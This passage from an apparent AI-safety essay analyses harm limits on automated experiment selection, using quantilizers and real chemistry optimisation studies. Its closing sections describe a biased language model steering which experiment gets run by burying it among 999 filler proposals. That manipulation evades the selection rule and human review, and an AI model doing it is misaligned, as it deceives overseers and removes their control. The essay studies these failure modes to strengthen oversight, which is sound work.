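The guarantee requires human proposals to be safe on average, which is hard to establish. If people examine 1,000 proposals and find none disastrous, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.3% are. Multiplying that by 100 gives a limit of 30%, which is useless. Confirming a rate below one in a million this way would take about three million proposals.

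An experiment must also be equally harmful no matter who picks it. A chemist who proposes a risky reaction may stand by with a fire extinguisher, while a robot following the same written instructions may not. The low accident rate of human proposals would then partly reflect precautions the robot does not take.

Repetition weakens the guarantee too. Over 50 rounds, a limit of one in 10,000 per round adds up to 0.5%. Harm that needs a combination of experiments is a more serious problem. For example, two experiments might be dangerous only if the second follows the first, and people might propose each one once in 1,000 times. People choosing independently in two rounds would run that sequence once in a million times. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 might pick each experiment up to one time in ten, and so run the sequence up to one time in 100.

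MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A laboratory could instead apply the quantilizer once to complete plans. If people would propose the dangerous two-step plan once in a million times, the quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10,000 times. But the laboratory would need people to write many complete plans, including what to do after each possible result.

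### A list of 1,728 reactions

*Bayesian Reaction Optimization as A Tool for Chemical Synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how people wrote a real candidate list. The researchers, from Princeton University and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, studied a key step in making an experimental drug. The reaction uses a palladium catalyst, and its yield depends on the ligand (a molecule that attaches to the palladium), the base, the solvent, the temperature and the concentration.

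They estimated conservatively that 100 ligands and ten options for each of the other four variables would cover the reasonable possibilities. That makes a million combinations, so they shortened the list in two steps:

| Step | Ligands | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Chemical intuition and earlier studies cut the rest to 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations; only ligands of one type from the company's library | 70 | 10,080 |
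| Software sorted the ligands into nine groups, and the researchers picked representatives | 12 | 1,728 |

In the last step, they left out all ligands that attach to the palladium at two points. They called this a simplifying assumption, but it was bold because the commercial process used such a ligand.

The laboratory then ran all 1,728 reactions so that the researchers could replay a search many times and know the right answer. Each replay began with five random reactions. A program using expected improvement then chose the rest in batches of five. Over 50 replays, it typically found conditions with the highest yield within 50 reactions, less than 3% of the list. Three combinations converted essentially all of the starting material into the product, and all three used the same unconventional ligand, CgMe-PPh.

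People had done as much of the narrowing as the program. Cutting a million combinations to 1,728 takes about 9.2 bits, and so does picking one of the best three from those 1,728. The program also benefited because the list treated every ligand alike. Shields and colleagues suspect that chemists favour ligands they know from related reactions. A quantilizer based on chemists' habits would have shared that bias and might have taken much longer to try CgMe-PPh.

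Adesiji and colleagues describe a contest, also based on these reactions, between 50 chemists and a program. The chemists did better than that account suggests, since 28 of them got within 1% of the highest yield. Every run of the program reached the highest yield. The chemists did worse partly because some of them stopped before using all 100 reactions they were allowed.

A reviewer objected that the team's lists were small enough to test completely, which defeats the purpose of a search. According to the *Peer Review File* (2021), the researchers responded by adding two reactions with lists of 180,000 and 312,500 combinations. The chemists chose each list's seven variables from experience. In one reaction, the program found conditions with a yield of 99%, compared with 60% for the company's usual conditions. In the other, it raised the yield from 36% under the laboratory's own published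 conditions to 69%. Nobody tested the remaining combinations, so these comparisons don't show how close the new conditions came to the best on each list.

### A robot with ten variables

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that carried out its chosen experiments without a person. The robot moved around a laboratory and tested mixtures for photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. A Bayesian optimisation program searched over ten variables and chose the experiments in batches. In eight days, the robot ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the first ones.

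With only three possible amounts for each variable, ten variables would give 59,049 combinations, and 688 experiments would cover about 1% of them. Finer steps would make the list far longer. Even with the coarse list, one choice takes about 16 bits and the complete run about 11,000. With a limit of 10 bits per choice, a robot that chooses every 17 minutes still uses up 500 bits in less than a day. People control such a run mainly through the variables and ranges they set beforehand, along with any alarms and the ability to stop it.

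The search also dropped ingredients that made the mixture perform worse. A list can therefore include some bad guesses with little harm, if they are unhelpful but not dangerous.

### What nobody put on the list

Leaving out a good candidate does more harm than including a poor one. CgMe-PPh was one of the 12 ligands that Shields and colleagues chose from 70. A random selection of 12 would have included it about one time in six, and without it, none of the three best combinations would have been on the list. The program would still have picked a best combination from the list, and its calculations would have been correct.

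In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers concede that a chemist's bias can exclude a component the reaction needs. They suggest that the search would then stall at a poor result, which could prompt the user to expand the list. This helps when people know what a good result would be. A chemist whose yield stalls at 60% knows that 40% is missing, though perhaps no conditions could do better. In a search for the mechanism of a drug, a missing experiment may leave no such sign. The rule can reach high confidence in the vessel theory because the list contains no experiment that could reveal the kidney theory.

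Software gives only limited help in judging candidates outside the list. After finishing the main study, Shields and colleagues tested two more ligands and checked whether models trained on the 1,728 reactions could predict the results. The best model predicted the first ligand's yields well. All the models did poorly on the second, mostly predicting yields that were too high, although its best conditions were still among their top predictions. Models like these can help people decide which ligand to add next, but only from ligands that someone has already named.

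A laboratory can reduce the problem by reserving some rounds for experiments outside the list, which a person proposes and checks each time. The selection rule cannot choose these experiments, so they don't widen its powers, but they take time and money that could have gone to candidates on the list.

### Combinations nobody has read

People usually make a long list by writing a few options for each variable and having a program generate every combination. At one minute each, reading all 312,500 combinations in the larger of the two added lists would take more than two and a half years of full-time work, so in effect people approved the options rather than each experiment.

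Some combinations do not work as written. In one of the added reactions, Shields and colleagues planned to measure out ingredients as solutions, but one of the bases did not dissolve properly in solvents such as toluene, so the chemists weighed out the solid and added it directly. They could notice and fix the problem because they were doing the work themselves. A robot might have added the wrong amount and recorded the result as if the amount were correct.

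People can sometimes check a grid without reading every line. A grid of ten variables with three options each has 59,049 combinations, but only 30 individual options and 405 pairs of options from different variables. If every danger comes from one option or from two together, such as a solvent that is explosive at a certain temperature, 435 checks will cover the whole grid. Dangers that need three options together would take another 3,240 checks. If raising any variable can only increase harm, people can check the single combination with every variable at its maximum. These shortcuts depend on knowing what kind of danger to expect, which is easier in a familiar reaction than in new science.

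### Who writes a list too long for people

The 2025 Scientist AI plan uses a generator because nobody could list every possible experiment. But Bengio and colleagues note that most research stays within one domain, where a narrow AI system might be enough. Lists suit this kind of research best. The chemists wanted a better yield from one known reaction, so they could describe every candidate by the same five or seven variables. Experiments on how a drug works are harder to arrange in a grid, because the pacemaker trial and the urine test are different kinds of experiment rather than different settings of one.

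A language model could write a long and varied list in minutes, but it would then do most of the choosing. Choosing 1,000 experiments from ten billion possibilities takes about 25,000 bits, even if their order doesn't matter. The selection rule adds only 10 bits when it picks one of them. A model biased towards one experiment could get it picked without influencing the rule or the predictor, by listing it with 999 less informative ones. A correct calculation would then rank it first.

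The quantilizer offers a partial answer if the model only imitates what people would propose. The laboratory could draw proposals from the model and pick at random from the top 1%. The limit on harm then depends on how well the model imitates people's caution. If it proposes disastrous experiments 100 times as often as people do, a rate of one in a million becomes one in 10,000, and the upper limit on the chance of picking one rises to one in 100. Ordinary tests of the model would probably miss this error, because they would rarely include such an experiment.

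A person can also read the model's 1,000 proposals and strike out the ones that look dangerous. This takes 17 hours, the same as checking a list that people wrote, or probably longer if the experiments are unfamiliar. But the person cannot tell from the list which good experiments the model left out.
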